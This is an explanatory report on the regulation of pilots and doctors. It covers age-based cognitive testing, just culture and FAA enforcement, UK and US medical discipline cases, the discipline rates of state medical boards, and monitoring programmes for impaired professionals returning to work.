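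Airlines don't have to prove any of this when they retire a pilot at 65, because Congress set that age. No such law requires Yale's policy. Yale argued that assessing older clinicians individually was "impossible or highly impractical," according to Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026). Since the hospital individually tests everyone over 70, it probably meant that ordinary reviews cannot show which clinicians need testing.

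The EEOC told the judge in 2022 that Yale had admitted it could not prove the policy made patients safer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022). This was the agency's best evidence. The lack of proof is a serious weakness, but proof would be hard to get, because Yale would have to show that clinicians who retired or accepted supervision would otherwise have harmed someone.

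Several healthcare organisations supported Yale in 2023, according to Law360's *Equal Employment Opportunity Comm v. Yale New Haven Hospital Inc*. The charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the EEOC, arguing that mental ability varies widely at every age and that people in stimulating professions such as medicine may decline less.

Both sides asked the judge for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a court can grant only if no important facts are in dispute. The judge refused both on 23 October 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *Yale New Haven Hospital can’t ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*). The two sides agreed that age is the best single predictor of cognitive decline and that decline can be hard to detect, but disagreed about whether the tests were vital to patients' safety and whether the policy was too broad. The trial must therefore examine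 what the age threshold is for, how Yale applies it and how well it works.

Yale could avoid treating older clinicians differently by testing everyone, but this would make a failed test a less reliable sign of impairment. If 1 per cent of all clinicians were impaired, about 92 per cent of those who failed the test in the earlier example would be fit. This is a good statistical reason to start testing at some age, but it does not show that 70 is the right age or that Yale's tests predict how well a doctor treats patients.

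### Reviewing the work instead

Some hospitals and regulators review older doctors' work instead of testing their memory. Stanford's medical centre dropped its cognitive tests in 2012 after its doctors lobbied against them, but kept peer reviews for those aged 75 and over. Ontario's regulator assesses doctors' practice at 70 and then every five years, and Manitoba's audits it at 75.

*Physicians and Cognitive Decline* argues that US state medical boards are better placed than hospitals to screen older doctors, because the age discrimination law covers only employers. Boards would still have to comply with disability law. They would also need a suitable test, and according to the article, nobody has found one that reliably predicts whether a doctor will provide good care.

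Reviewing a doctor's work avoids that problem, but it takes more time, so regulators tend to do it less often. If each check caught 85 per cent of problems, the earlier formula gives an average delay of about 16 months with checks every two years, and almost three and a half years with checks every five. A hospital could combine the two methods by giving a short test every two years and having colleagues review the work of anyone who fails it.

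## Should an honest error cost a pilot or doctor the licence?

Every pilot or doctor who works for long enough makes mistakes. Taking away a licence after a serious one removes someone who may be dangerous and warns others to be careful. It also gives them a reason to hide their own mistakes, so airlines and hospitals don't hear about the confusing chart or badly labelled drug that will mislead the next person.

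### Where just culture draws the line

Just culture is the usual compromise. In the version that the American engineer David Marx popularised in healthcare, managers sort behaviour into three kinds and respond differently to each:

- **Error** is unintended. A pilot means to set 10,000 feet and dials 11,000. The manager supports the pilot and looks for the cause.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut that someone wrongly believes is safe. A nurse stops checking wristbands because the patient has always been the right one. The manager coaches the nurse and asks why the shortcut was tempting.
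- **Recklessness** means knowingly taking a serious risk with no good reason, as a surgeon does by operating drunk. The manager punishes it.

The outcome of an honest error is not supposed to affect how the pilot or doctor is treated. Two pilots who set the same wrong altitude should get the same response, even if only one of them comes close to another aeroplane.

Managers often also apply a substitution test, in which they consider whether a similarly qualified peer would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the person achieves little, because a replacement would make the same mistake. But a dangerous habit that the whole workforce shares will pass this test, and peers who know that a patient died may overestimate how well they would have done. Failing the test doesn't prove recklessness, since the person may only need more training.

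### What happens after an American pilot's error

A pilot who enters the wrong altitude and climbs 600 feet too high can report the mistake confidentially to NASA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the FAA began the scheme in 1975 and had NASA handle the reports because pilots would tell an outsider more. NASA posts back the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it and removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

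A controller may have seen the same climb on radar, in which case the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

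The first condition is narrower than it sounds. For decades the leading interpretation came from a 1982 court case, *Ferguson v. NTSB*, according to Rotor & Wing International. Under that ruling, an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice. A pilot who misreads the altimeter qualifies for the waiver, but one who chooses not to look at it does not. The waiver therefore excludes much of what is called at-risk behaviour in just culture.

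Many airlines also run a safety action program, in which a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews pilots' reports. If the committee accepts a report, the pilot completes any training it recommends and the FAA takes no legal action. The committee rejects reports of deliberate or criminal conduct.

Since the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Philosophy* (2015) took effect in June 2015, inspectors have had a milder first option than legal enforcement, even for errors that nobody reported. The current version, *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022), favours training or better procedures when the cause is a simple mistake, a misunderstanding or diminished skill. Inspectors should use legal enforcement for intentional or reckless violations, other unacceptable risks, and people who refuse to fix a problem. Repeated violations "might"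 also lead to it.

| FAA response | Typical reason | Effect on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance action | Honest mistake or faded skill | Advice or retraining, with no penalty |
| Administrative action | Violation that needs a formal record | Warning notice or letter of correction |
| Re-examination | Doubts about competence | Must pass a test to keep the certificate |
| Fine or fixed suspension | Deliberate or reckless violation | Pays, or stops flying for a set time |
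| Indefinite suspension | Pilot has not shown that they are qualified | Stops flying until they do |
| Revocation | Pilot lacks the skill or judgement to hold a certificate | Must apply for a new one |

A pilot who loses a certificate under an emergency order has ten days to appeal to the NTSB, half the usual time. An administrative law judge hears the case first. Either side can then appeal to the full board, and after that the pilot can go to a federal court.

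The FAA still regularly suspends certificates and imposes fines, according to Aviation Week's *Point Of Law* article on whether the agency will reverse its friendlier 2015 policy. The National Law Review noted that the FAA had not applied the policy uniformly, so two pilots who make the same mistake may get different treatment. Comparing the number of legal actions before and after 2015 would be a poor test of the policy, because inspectors are now told to bring fewer. The number should fall even if pilots make as many mistakes as before.

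### Europe's rules bind employers too

Since November 2015, EU Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers and engineers to report listed types of serious event within 72 hours. In return, a national authority may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that it learned about only from a report, and employers may not penalise staff over what they report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, and national criminal law still applies.

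The American waiver is broader in one way, because it can protect a pilot even when the FAA learns of the violation from radar. But the NASA scheme binds only the FAA, so a US airline can still discipline the pilot unless it has agreed not to. Airlines commonly make such agreements for flight data and safety action programs.

### The crew that flew past Minneapolis

On 21 October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 stopped answering the radio while carrying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis. They were silent for 77 minutes and flew more than 100 miles past the airport, according to AVweb's *Northwest’s Wandering Crew May Fly Again*. They had taken out their laptops, against company policy, to discuss a new crew scheduling system. Both remembered hearing voices on the radio, according to AIN's *FAA Revokes Northwest Flight 188 Pilot Licenses* (2009). They noticed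 where they were only when a flight attendant called them, then turned around and landed safely.

The FAA revoked both certificates in an emergency order six days later. In its letter to the captain, the agency described the pilots as "on a frolic of your own" (MPR News, *FAA revokes licenses of wayward Northwest pilots*, 2009). The pilots appealed and denied breaking any rule "intentionally or willfully", according to Aircrew Buzz (2010).

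The Fear of Landing blog post *Northwest Flight 188* argues that no single thing the crew did was damning. Pilots regularly use laptops in the cockpit, miss radio calls or select the wrong frequency, and don't normally face revocation for it. By the substitution test, many of the crew's colleagues might have opened the laptops too.

The FAA could reply that few colleagues would have missed an hour of radio calls. That is probably true, but it also shows how hard it is to ignore the result. A crew that looked up from the laptops after five minutes would have taken the same initial risk, and nobody would have heard about it. The pilots chose to open the laptops but did not choose to lose track of the flight. This looks more like at-risk behaviour with an alarming result than recklessness, although both pilots kept it up for a very long time.

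The pilots dropped their appeals in March 2010 without admitting wrongdoing, so no judge settled the question. The FAA let them apply for new certificates from 29 August, about two months earlier than usual. In practice, the revocation worked like a ten-month suspension, after which they had to retake all their written and flying tests. In 2012 Congress banned airline pilots from using laptops for personal purposes at the controls, which did more to address the underlying problem than punishing one crew.

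### The doctor whom the courts struck off and restored

Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee children's doctor at Leicester Royal Infirmary. On 18 February 2011, soon after returning from 14 months of maternity leave, she treated Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with pneumonia who had gone into septic shock. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Bawa-Garba -v- GMC* (2018), she first treated him for a stomach infection and dehydration. She looked at his chest X-ray about three hours after it was taken, and nurses gave him antibiotics an hour after that. She did not ask a consultant for help with his care. Jack died that evening.

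The hospital had also failed Jack. Because of a computer fault, the results of blood tests she ordered at about 10.45 am did not reach her until 4.15 pm. The hospital was short of staff, and she was covering the emergency department and a ward as well as the children's assessment unit. A nurse did not tell her that Jack was getting worse. She said she had worked for 12 or 13 hours without a break.

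In November 2015 a jury convicted her of manslaughter by gross negligence, which required it to find her conduct "truly exceptionally bad". The judge gave her a two-year suspended prison sentence, unusually light for this crime.

A medical tribunal then found that she had corrected her failings, had worked safely for almost four years after Jack's death, and was no more likely to fail suddenly than any other reasonably competent doctor. In June 2017 it suspended her registration for 12 months, mainly to maintain public confidence and professional standards.

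The GMC thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court replaced the suspension with erasure, which removes a doctor from the register for at least five years (*General Medical Council v Dr Bawa-Garba*, 2018). The judges held that the tribunal had not given the jury's verdict enough weight. In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It reasoned that the jury had judged her past conduct, while the tribunal had to decide how best to protect the public in future and could therefore consider the hospital's failings. It also rejected any presumption that a doctor with this conviction should be struck off.

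Her case does not fit easily into just culture's three categories. The tribunal found that she had been neither deliberate nor reckless, which suggests error or at-risk behaviour. But the crime depends on how far a doctor's care falls below the expected standard, and a doctor can fall far below it without knowingly taking a risk. The substitution test does not settle the matter either, because prosecution experts said any competent junior doctor would have recognised that Jack was in shock, while a defence expert said his symptoms were subtle.

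On the tribunal's findings, which the GMC did not challenge, striking her off would not have made patients safer. The High Court still had a serious argument, because patients need to trust doctors, and a regulator that keeps someone on the register after such a conviction can look as if it is protecting the profession. The Court of Appeal relied on a warning in an older ruling against sacrificing "the career of an otherwise competent and useful doctor" to satisfy a demand for blame.

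### Did doctors become less candid?

Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's written reflections, the notes trainees make about their own mistakes, to convict her. Capsticks' *70% of GPs say writing reflective notes is unsafe following Bawa-Garba* (2018) explains that the reflections were not evidence against her, although her appraiser's notes formed part of a witness statement. The 70 per cent figure comes from a GPonline poll of 400 GPs, in which 58 per cent said they had changed how they recorded reflections. Pulse reported that only a quarter of the 8,000 doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, were happy to record them.

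These surveys asked doctors about a case that had angered many of them, and doctors with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. But Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues (2021) were already surveying doctors about the GMC for another project when the High Court struck Dr Bawa-Garba off. In *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case*, they could therefore compare 253 doctors who answered before that ruling with 149 who answered between the two rulings and 71 who answered after the second.

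Doctors' confidence that the GMC's disciplinary procedures were fair fell by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale after Dr Hadiza Bawa-Garba was struck off, then partly recovered. Their intention to reflect on their work or raise concerns did not change.

That is encouraging, but each group contained different doctors, the last group was small, and a doctor who intends to be honest may still leave the worst details out of a written note. Fear of written records also persisted among some GP trainees who had qualified abroad. In the study *‘I feel many of my reflections are forced’*, they still mentioned the case years later as a reason to be careful about what they wrote.

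### Does protecting people make anyone safer?

The case for just culture depends on two claims: that people report more when they are protected, and that more reports lead to less harm. The first claim has better support. In 2001, Denmark made aviation reports confidential, protected the people who filed them, and made reporting compulsory. Its air traffic control company received nearly 1,000 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Because reporting also became compulsory, protection may not explain the whole increase, but an increase that large is still some evidence for the claim.

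In medicine the evidence is weaker and mostly concerns what people say deters them from reporting incidents. Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024) surveyed surgeons at one American hospital for *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, but only 39 of the 116 they contacted replied.

The second claim is plausible, since an airline can't fix a confusing chart that nobody reports, but it is very hard to test. A rise in reports may mean that work has become more dangerous or that people have become more honest. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but engines, navigation and training have also improved.

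The answer depends heavily on how much leniency increases reporting. Suppose pilots at an airline make 1,000 errors of some kind a year under a strict regime and report 10 per cent of them. Under a lenient regime they become slightly more careless and make 1,050, but report 60 per cent. The airline gets 530 more reports, and it needs to prevent only about one error for every 11 of them to offset the 50 extra errors. If the share reported rose only to 15 per cent, the airline would get just 58 more reports and would have to use nearly every one to prevent an error.

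### Repeat offenders and the people who judge them

Critics worry that regulators who forgive honest mistakes will keep forgiving the same person. The American rules partly allow this. NASA removes the names from its reports, so nobody can tell whether several came from one pilot. The five-year condition on the waiver covers only violations that the FAA has formally found, so a pilot could go through retraining repeatedly and still qualify.

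A second violation deserves attention, but it is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem. Suppose 2 per cent of pilots are careless and break a rule once every five years on average, while the rest do so once every 20 years. If violations happen at random, a pilot with at least two in five years has about a 17 per cent chance of being one of the careless ones. That gives the FAA good reason to re-examine the pilot but not to revoke the certificate, though the bigger danger is that nobody keeps count of violations.

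The other main criticism is that whoever decides what is reckless often has something to lose. A hospital that blames one doctor can avoid explaining why it was short of staff. An airline may ignore a shortcut for years because it saves time, then call it reckless after an accident. Independent investigators and appeals reduce this problem, which is partly why British doctors care so much about who can challenge a tribunal's decision.

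In 2018, after the High Court's ruling, a government-commissioned review led by Sir Norman Williams recommended that the GMC lose its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. The panel thought this right had made doctors distrustful, according to the law firm Carson McDowell (2026). The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, would have kept its own right to appeal. The government accepted the recommendation but did not carry it out.

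In March 2026 the government reversed its position and said the GMC would keep its right of appeal, citing Lord Mann's review of antisemitism and other racism in the NHS (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2026). It also proposed letting the GMC appeal against interim decisions, which restrict doctors while an investigation continues. Thirteen medical organisations objected, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Coalition formed to oppose GMC's right of appeal*. The BMA (2026) says it began legal action, arguing that ministers had misdescribed Lord Mann's recommendations, and that the government agreed in July to consult again.

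The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) opened on 3 December 2026 and runs until 11 February 2027. The General Medical Council (GMC) has won about 70 per cent of its appeals, so courts have often agreed that a tribunal was too lenient. But the Professional Standards Authority has won 88 per cent of its appeals. If the Authority took over the GMC's strongest cases, the public would lose little protection, and doctors would no longer face a regulator that can prosecute them, lose, and then ask a court for a harsher penalty.

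## Why do US medical boards rarely revoke a licence?

Critics of American state medical boards usually say that they punish doctors too lightly, while critics of the GMC often say that it is too harsh. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 1,196 serious disciplinary actions by all the boards in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019 (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024, *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*). From 2021 to 2023, the boards averaged 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, or about one for every 1,200.

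| Board | Doctors licensed, 2022 | Serious actions a year | Rate per 1,000 doctors | Rank (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 53,110 | 97 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Alaska | 5,540 | 5 | 0.90 | 15 |
| California (main board) | 155,684 | 113 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Pennsylvania (main board) | 55,824 | 14 | 0.26 | 52 |
| Georgia | 41,659 | 10 | 0.24 | 53 |
| Indiana | 32,017 | 5 | 0.17 | 54 |

A serious action is one that clearly affects a doctor's ability to practise. This includes revocations, suspensions, restrictions, refusals to renew, and the surrender of a licence during an investigation, so the number of revocations is even lower than these figures.

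The count leaves out probation. Oshel and Steinbrook argue that boards cannot enforce most of its conditions, such as having a chaperone during pelvic examinations, and that many barely change how the doctor works.

### Are the boards different, or the doctors?

Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think doctors are more dangerous in one state than another, so they attribute the differences in rates of serious action to the boards. This explanation is convincing for the biggest gaps. Ohio's rate was almost 11 times that of neighbouring Indiana, and Ohio's doctors are surely not 11 times as dangerous. At Ohio's rate, Indiana would have taken about 58 serious actions a year instead of five, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

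Pennsylvania's main medical board took 84 serious disciplinary actions in 2017, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Doctors cannot have improved quickly enough to explain this drop. But serious actions by the state's separate board for osteopathic doctors also fell to zero in 2023, so the cause may be a change in how Pennsylvania handles or reports discipline rather than greater leniency.

Smaller gaps between states mean much less. Public Citizen (2010) ranked Alaska best, but it was 15th for 2021 to 2023. According to *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026), Alaska is back at the top in the newest edition, which covers 2023 to 2025 and came out on 12 November 2026. Alaska has so few doctors that about five additional serious actions a year would have put it level with Ohio in 2021 to 2023. Indiana and Georgia are still at the bottom.

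The ranking also counts licences rather than practising doctors. A doctor with licences in five states appears in all five totals, so a state where many licence holders live elsewhere can look more lenient than it is.

One big investigation can also raise a state's rate. Ohio's board reopened old sexual misconduct complaints after a scandal at Ohio State University, which may help explain why its serious actions rose from 67 in 2020 to 114 in 2021. They then fell to 88 a year, which would still have ranked Ohio first.

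A more basic objection is that nobody knows how many doctors a board should discipline. John Harris, who studied state discipline rates, made this point in Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*, though he added that no state should want to be at either extreme. Rankings also depend on which actions they count. Harris found that Delaware had one of the highest rates for discipline of all kinds between 2010 and 2014, but the state ranked 51st for serious actions from 2021 to 2023. Delaware may have become more lenient, or it may prefer milder penalties.

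Milder penalties are sometimes appropriate. FSMB points out that boards can resolve some problems with extra education or training. A board that retrains a struggling surgeon early does not raise its place in the ranking, although it may protect patients better than a board that waits and then suspends the surgeon.

### Doctors who had already been flagged

The records of individual doctors provide better evidence of leniency. Since 1990 a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, has collected reports of malpractice payments and of discipline by boards and hospitals. Boards and hospitals can look up a doctor by name, but patients cannot. Oshel and Steinbrook used an anonymous version of the database to see how often boards had acted against doctors with worrying records.

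| Doctor's record | Doctors | No board action of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more malpractice payments since 1990 | 9,837 | 75% |
| Hospital or similar body limited privileges for more than 30 days | 17,054 | 48% |
| Peers judged the doctor an immediate threat to health or safety | 933 | 46% |

The malpractice figure is the easiest to dispute. FSMB says claims are not always a reliable measure of competence, because they vary with specialty and patients, and because some insurers can settle without consulting the doctor. The last row is much harder to dispute. Some of those doctors may have retired before a board could act, and some hospitals may have been wrong, but boards never even reprimanded about 430 doctors whose own colleagues considered them an immediate danger.

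### How a few doctors account for many claims

*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) analysed 66,426 paid malpractice claims against 54,099 doctors over ten years. About 1 per cent of all doctors accounted for 32 per cent of the claims.

Some concentration of paid claims is inevitable, because a few doctors will be unlucky more than once. The figures imply roughly 870,000 doctors. If all had faced the same risk, about 2,400 would have had two or more paid claims by chance, but about 8,700 did.

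Specialty explains part of the excess, since neurosurgeons were four times as likely as psychiatrists to have a further claim. But even after adjusting for such differences, doctors with three paid claims had three times the risk of another compared with doctors who had one. Studdert conceded to Boodman (2016) that some of them may take on riskier patients, but thought substandard care was the obvious explanation for the rest.

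A board that removed this 1 per cent would not prevent 32 per cent of claims, because it can identify these doctors only after patients have made the claims. It would also be unfair to revoke a licence based only on the number of paid claims. Doctors with three paid claims had a 24 per cent chance of another within two years, so about three in four had no further one in that time. That risk is a good reason to examine a doctor's work, and some boards investigate after a certain number of settlements.

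Most doctors with many malpractice claims keep practising. Among nearly 481,000 doctors aged 35 to 65 who treated Medicare patients between 2008 and 2015, 449 had five or more paid claims, and about 93 per cent of them continued to practise. Contrary to a common fear, doctors with many claims were no more likely than others to move to a new state, but those with five or more had about 2.4 times the odds of moving into solo practice, where fewer colleagues can see a mistake or offer help.

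### Where a complaint gets lost

Boards depend on complaints, and most members of the public do not know that the boards exist, according to McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*

Even a complaint from an expert can fail to stop a dangerous doctor. In 2010 a cancer nurse told Michigan's board that the oncologist Farid Fata was harming patients with drugs they did not need. About a year later the state told her by letter that it had found no wrongdoing. Fata went on harming patients until 2013, when his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal authorities shut down his practice. He is serving a 45-year sentence. McIntosh and colleagues cite research on 280 cases of grave misconduct by doctors, which found that somebody had ignored a report in at least a fifth of them.

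Hospitals see much more of a doctor's work than a board does, but they can avoid reporting what they see. Oshel and Steinbrook describe deals in which a doctor resigns just before the hospital opens an investigation, or just after it closes one without acting. The hospital then has nothing to report to the Data Bank. The Data Bank also receives no report on a doctor when a malpractice settlement names only the hospital. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* cites an estimate that this "corporate shield" leads to an undercount of about 20 per cent.

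Many boards do not look at the reports that the Data Bank does receive. Federal law requires hospitals to check it when they grant privileges and every two years afterwards, but does not require boards to check it. For $2.50 per doctor a year, a board can get an alert within 24 hours of any new report. In 2023, 32 boards had not signed up any doctors. FSMB runs its own service, which alerts a board when another state disciplines one of its doctors. This makes it harder for doctors to escape a disciplinary record by moving to another state, but it does not help if no state has disciplined them.

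Once a board opens a case, patients may wait years for a result. In Washington state, a woman complained about a gynaecologist in January 2022, and three more patients had complained by the end of 2024. The board filed formal charges of sexual misconduct in April 2025 (Hiruko (2026), in *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct*). State law requires the board to notify the media, but it took six weeks to announce the charges, and the gynaecologist could still see patients during that time. Hiruko (2026) reports in *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused* that the board did not announce charges against 12 other doctors until their cases were over. In Arizona, a September 2026 report found that the board's delays were putting patients at risk (Fischer (2026), in *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers patients*).

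A lack of money is one reason for the delays. Georgia's board blames its backlog on a staff shortage and plans to ask for 25 new posts, according to Teegardin. Doctors' licence fees could pay for some of them, but the state spends much of that money on other things. Auditors recommended six years ago that the board keep its fees, but lawmakers largely ignored their recommendations (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026, *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors*).

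Proving a case can also be expensive. To prove negligence, a board usually has to pay other doctors to testify about what a competent doctor would have done. Negligence was the most common offence in disciplinary cases in the five most populous states, at 28.7 per cent of the total, according to *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation*.

A board that cannot afford a hearing has a strong incentive to settle. At least 17 patients had accused the neurologist Philip Leonard of sexual misconduct by the time the Texas Medical Board restricted his licence in 2004. A jury had acquitted him in the one case that went to trial. The board barred him from seeing female patients for ten years but let him keep practising. According to McIntosh and colleagues, the board's former president said it could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid a costly appeal. Leonard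 began treating women again in 2014. A male patient complained of similar behaviour the following year, and Leonard lost his licence in 2018.

Finally, most of the people who vote on a case are doctors. Georgia's board has 13 doctors and two members of the public. FSMB recommends that a quarter of members come from the public, which would mean about four in Georgia. Doctors understand the medicine, but they may find it easier to imagine losing their own licence than being the patient. McIntosh and colleagues report that boards with members who are not doctors tend to take severe action more often, as do boards with adequate budgets. Neither finding proves cause and effect, since a state that takes discipline seriously may both appoint such members and fund its board adequately.

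### Who could have stopped Christopher Duntsch?

Between 2011 and 2013, the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on fewer than 40 patients in and around Dallas. He injured most of them, and two died.

| Body | What it did |
|---|---|
| Training programme in Memphis | Its senior surgeons recommended him |
| Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano | Let him resign in April 2012, after one patient became quadriplegic and another bled to death. Did not report him to the Data Bank |
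| Dallas Medical Center | Gave him temporary privileges in July 2012. He left within days, after one patient died and he badly injured another. Did not report him |
| University General Hospital, Dallas | Let him operate until June 2013 |
| Texas Medical Board | Received a surgeon's complaint in 2012, suspended his licence in June 2013 and revoked it that December |
| Dallas County prosecutors | Charged him in 2015. A jury convicted him in 2017, and he received a life sentence |

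Baylor had the best opportunity to stop Duntsch because it knew about several bad operations, whereas each later hospital at first knew only what others told it. A hospital that checked the Data Bank, as the law requires, would have found no warning from Baylor. Duntsch did not even need to leave the Dallas area to keep operating.

The board could have prevented the last injuries. Robert Henderson, the surgeon who complained, had operated on one of Duntsch's patients to repair the damage and had seen how bad the work was. The board could suspend a doctor before finishing an investigation, but it took about a year to suspend Duntsch. Some caution was understandable, because surgeons do sometimes attack a competitor unfairly, and few people would have believed a trained neurosurgeon could be this bad. But the board could have checked Henderson's complaint quickly by comparing scans from before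 and after a few operations.

Most of the other safeguards in medicine would have been too slow to stop someone who did this much damage in two years. Insurers often take years to pay a malpractice claim, and specialist exams come only every ten years.

### Which reforms would help?

The cheapest proposal is to make every board use the Data Bank's alerts. In Georgia, which licenses about 55,000 doctors, that would cost roughly $140,000 a year. New Jersey and Texas have passed laws that require their boards to check the Data Bank or sign up for alerts.

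There is little evidence that alerts lead boards to discipline more doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook's own ranking contradicts their claim that, apart from Wyoming's, all the boards that have signed up nearly all their doctors rank in the top 20. Massachusetts is 38th, Florida's osteopathic board is 28th, and three of the others are too small to rank. Alerts are still worth $2.50, because a board can hardly investigate a problem it has not heard of, but they would not have exposed Duntsch while his hospitals did not report him.

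Stopping hospitals from hiding problems would probably do more. Oshel and Steinbrook want the Data Bank to be able to audit hospitals' reporting and penalise managers who evade it. The penalties would need to be large, because a surgeon may sue a hospital that reports them, but the hospital can pass the danger to somebody else by accepting a quiet resignation.

They also want Congress to open the Data Bank to the public. Patients have an interest in knowing whether a hospital has restricted their surgeon. The American Medical Association has long opposed the idea. Publicity could make the records less complete, since doctors would have more reason to fight a fair claim or insist that the hospital's name go on the settlement. Congress would be wise to close the corporate shield loophole first.

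The hardest question is how much proof a board should need. Oshel and Steinbrook favour a "preponderance of evidence", the more-likely-than-not standard that the GMC also has to meet. Some states demand the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", which New Hampshire's legislature voted to adopt in 2024. A higher standard does not have to stop a board from acting. Ohio's board applies it to emergency suspensions (De Pew, 2025, *Formal Action Report*) and still has one of the highest rates of serious action in the country.

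Supporters of the higher standard argue that losing a licence ends a doctor's career, and that removing a good doctor also harms patients. Suppose a board has 100 cases, each with evidence that makes it 60 per cent likely that the doctor is dangerous. If the board needs only a preponderance of the evidence, it can revoke all 100 licences, 40 of them wrongly. If it needs clear and convincing evidence, it will probably revoke none, and 60 dangerous doctors will keep working.

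More investigators would make this choice easier, because better evidence would let boards be more certain in many of those cases. Until then, a board could restrict a doctor's practice on weaker evidence than it requires for revocation. It would have to finish investigations quickly, though, because a restriction that kept an innocent surgeon from operating for three years could do almost as much harm as revocation.

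## How do suspended or impaired professionals get their authority back?

A medical board that restricts a doctor's licence instead of revoking it needs a way to decide when to lift the restriction. When the problem is skill, a test may be enough. The Northwest pilots who flew past Minneapolis could get new certificates by retaking their exams. Recovery from addiction is harder to test, because someone can be sober on the day of a test and drinking again a month later.

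In the United States, state physician health programs (PHPs) let suspended or impaired doctors return to work and then monitor them for years. HIMS, which began in 1974 as the Human Intervention Motivation Study, does the same for pilots.

### How a doctor returns to practice

The first PHPs, in the 1970s, were groups of doctors who volunteered to help their colleagues. They grew into formal agencies that work under the authority of state licensing boards. McLellan, Skipper and colleagues (2008), in *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians treated for substance use disorders*, describe the usual steps:

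1. A colleague, hospital or licensing board refers a doctor who seems to have a problem with alcohol, drugs or mental illness.
2. If a formal evaluation confirms the problem, the doctor signs a contract. Nobody takes further action as long as the doctor completes treatment and monitoring.
3. The doctor enters treatment, which the PHP coordinates but does not provide. In the study, 78 per cent of doctors first went to a residential centre, for an average of 72 days.
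4. If treatment goes well, the doctor can return to work under supervision about six months after starting it.
5. For about five years, the doctor phones the PHP every working day to find out whether to report for a random test. The tests come about four times a month at first, and later once or twice. Monitors also visit the doctor's workplace unannounced.

Doctors do not usually lose their licence after one positive test. Most programmes responded by re-evaluating the doctor, testing more often or intensifying treatment, and 42 per cent also told the licensing board, the hospital or another body. After a second positive test, programmes almost always told the board, which could restrict, suspend or revoke the licence.

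### How a pilot returns to flying

According to the HIMS programme's own figures, 28 per cent of the pilots who entered it referred themselves, 24 per cent came after an off-duty drink-driving citation and only 8 per cent after failing a government-required test. Some of the pilots who referred themselves did so because an incident had already put their medical certificate at risk.

A pilot with alcohol or drug dependence must stop flying and usually spends about 30 days in residential treatment. A medical examiner with HIMS training then oversees the case. According to the FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners*, the pilot also needs separate psychiatric and neuropsychological evaluations because these specialists look for different problems. If the FAA is satisfied, it grants a special issuance, and the pilot can fly again under conditions that ease over time. The FAA's *HIMS Step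 Down Plan* (2021) sets out the minimum requirements.

| | Year 1 | Years 2–4 | Years 5–7 | Year 8 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 14 a year, or a portable breath monitor | 14 a year, or a portable breath monitor | 4 blood tests a year | None listed |
| Support group, such as Alcoholics Anonymous | Twice a week | Twice a week | Weekly | None listed |
| Assessments by a manager and by a fellow pilot | Monthly | Monthly | None listed | None listed |
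| HIMS examiner | Every 3 months | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | At each medical examination |
| Aftercare sessions | Weekly | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The FAA decides whether a pilot can leave the first phase. After that, the examiner can usually approve the next step. The third phase requires four clean years in a row, and the fourth requires seven. The examiner must report any positive test to the FAA immediately. If a pilot relapses, the count starts again from the date of a new authorisation, according to the FAA's *HIMS Step Down Transition Supplement* (2023). Pilots must abstain for the rest of their flying careers.

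### What happened to 904 doctors?

McLellan and colleagues followed every doctor with a substance use disorder who entered one of 16 state physician health programmes (PHPs) between September 1995 and September 2001. They used the programmes' records and laboratory results rather than the doctors' own reports, which is a strength of the study. Half of the doctors had mainly misused alcohol and about a third had misused opiates.

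Of the 904 doctors, 102 moved out of their programme's area and the researchers lost track of them. Of the remaining 802 doctors, 515 completed their contracts, 132 had their contracts extended and 155 failed to finish. Five years after starting, 79 per cent of the 802 had a licence and were working, and 11 per cent had lost their licences.

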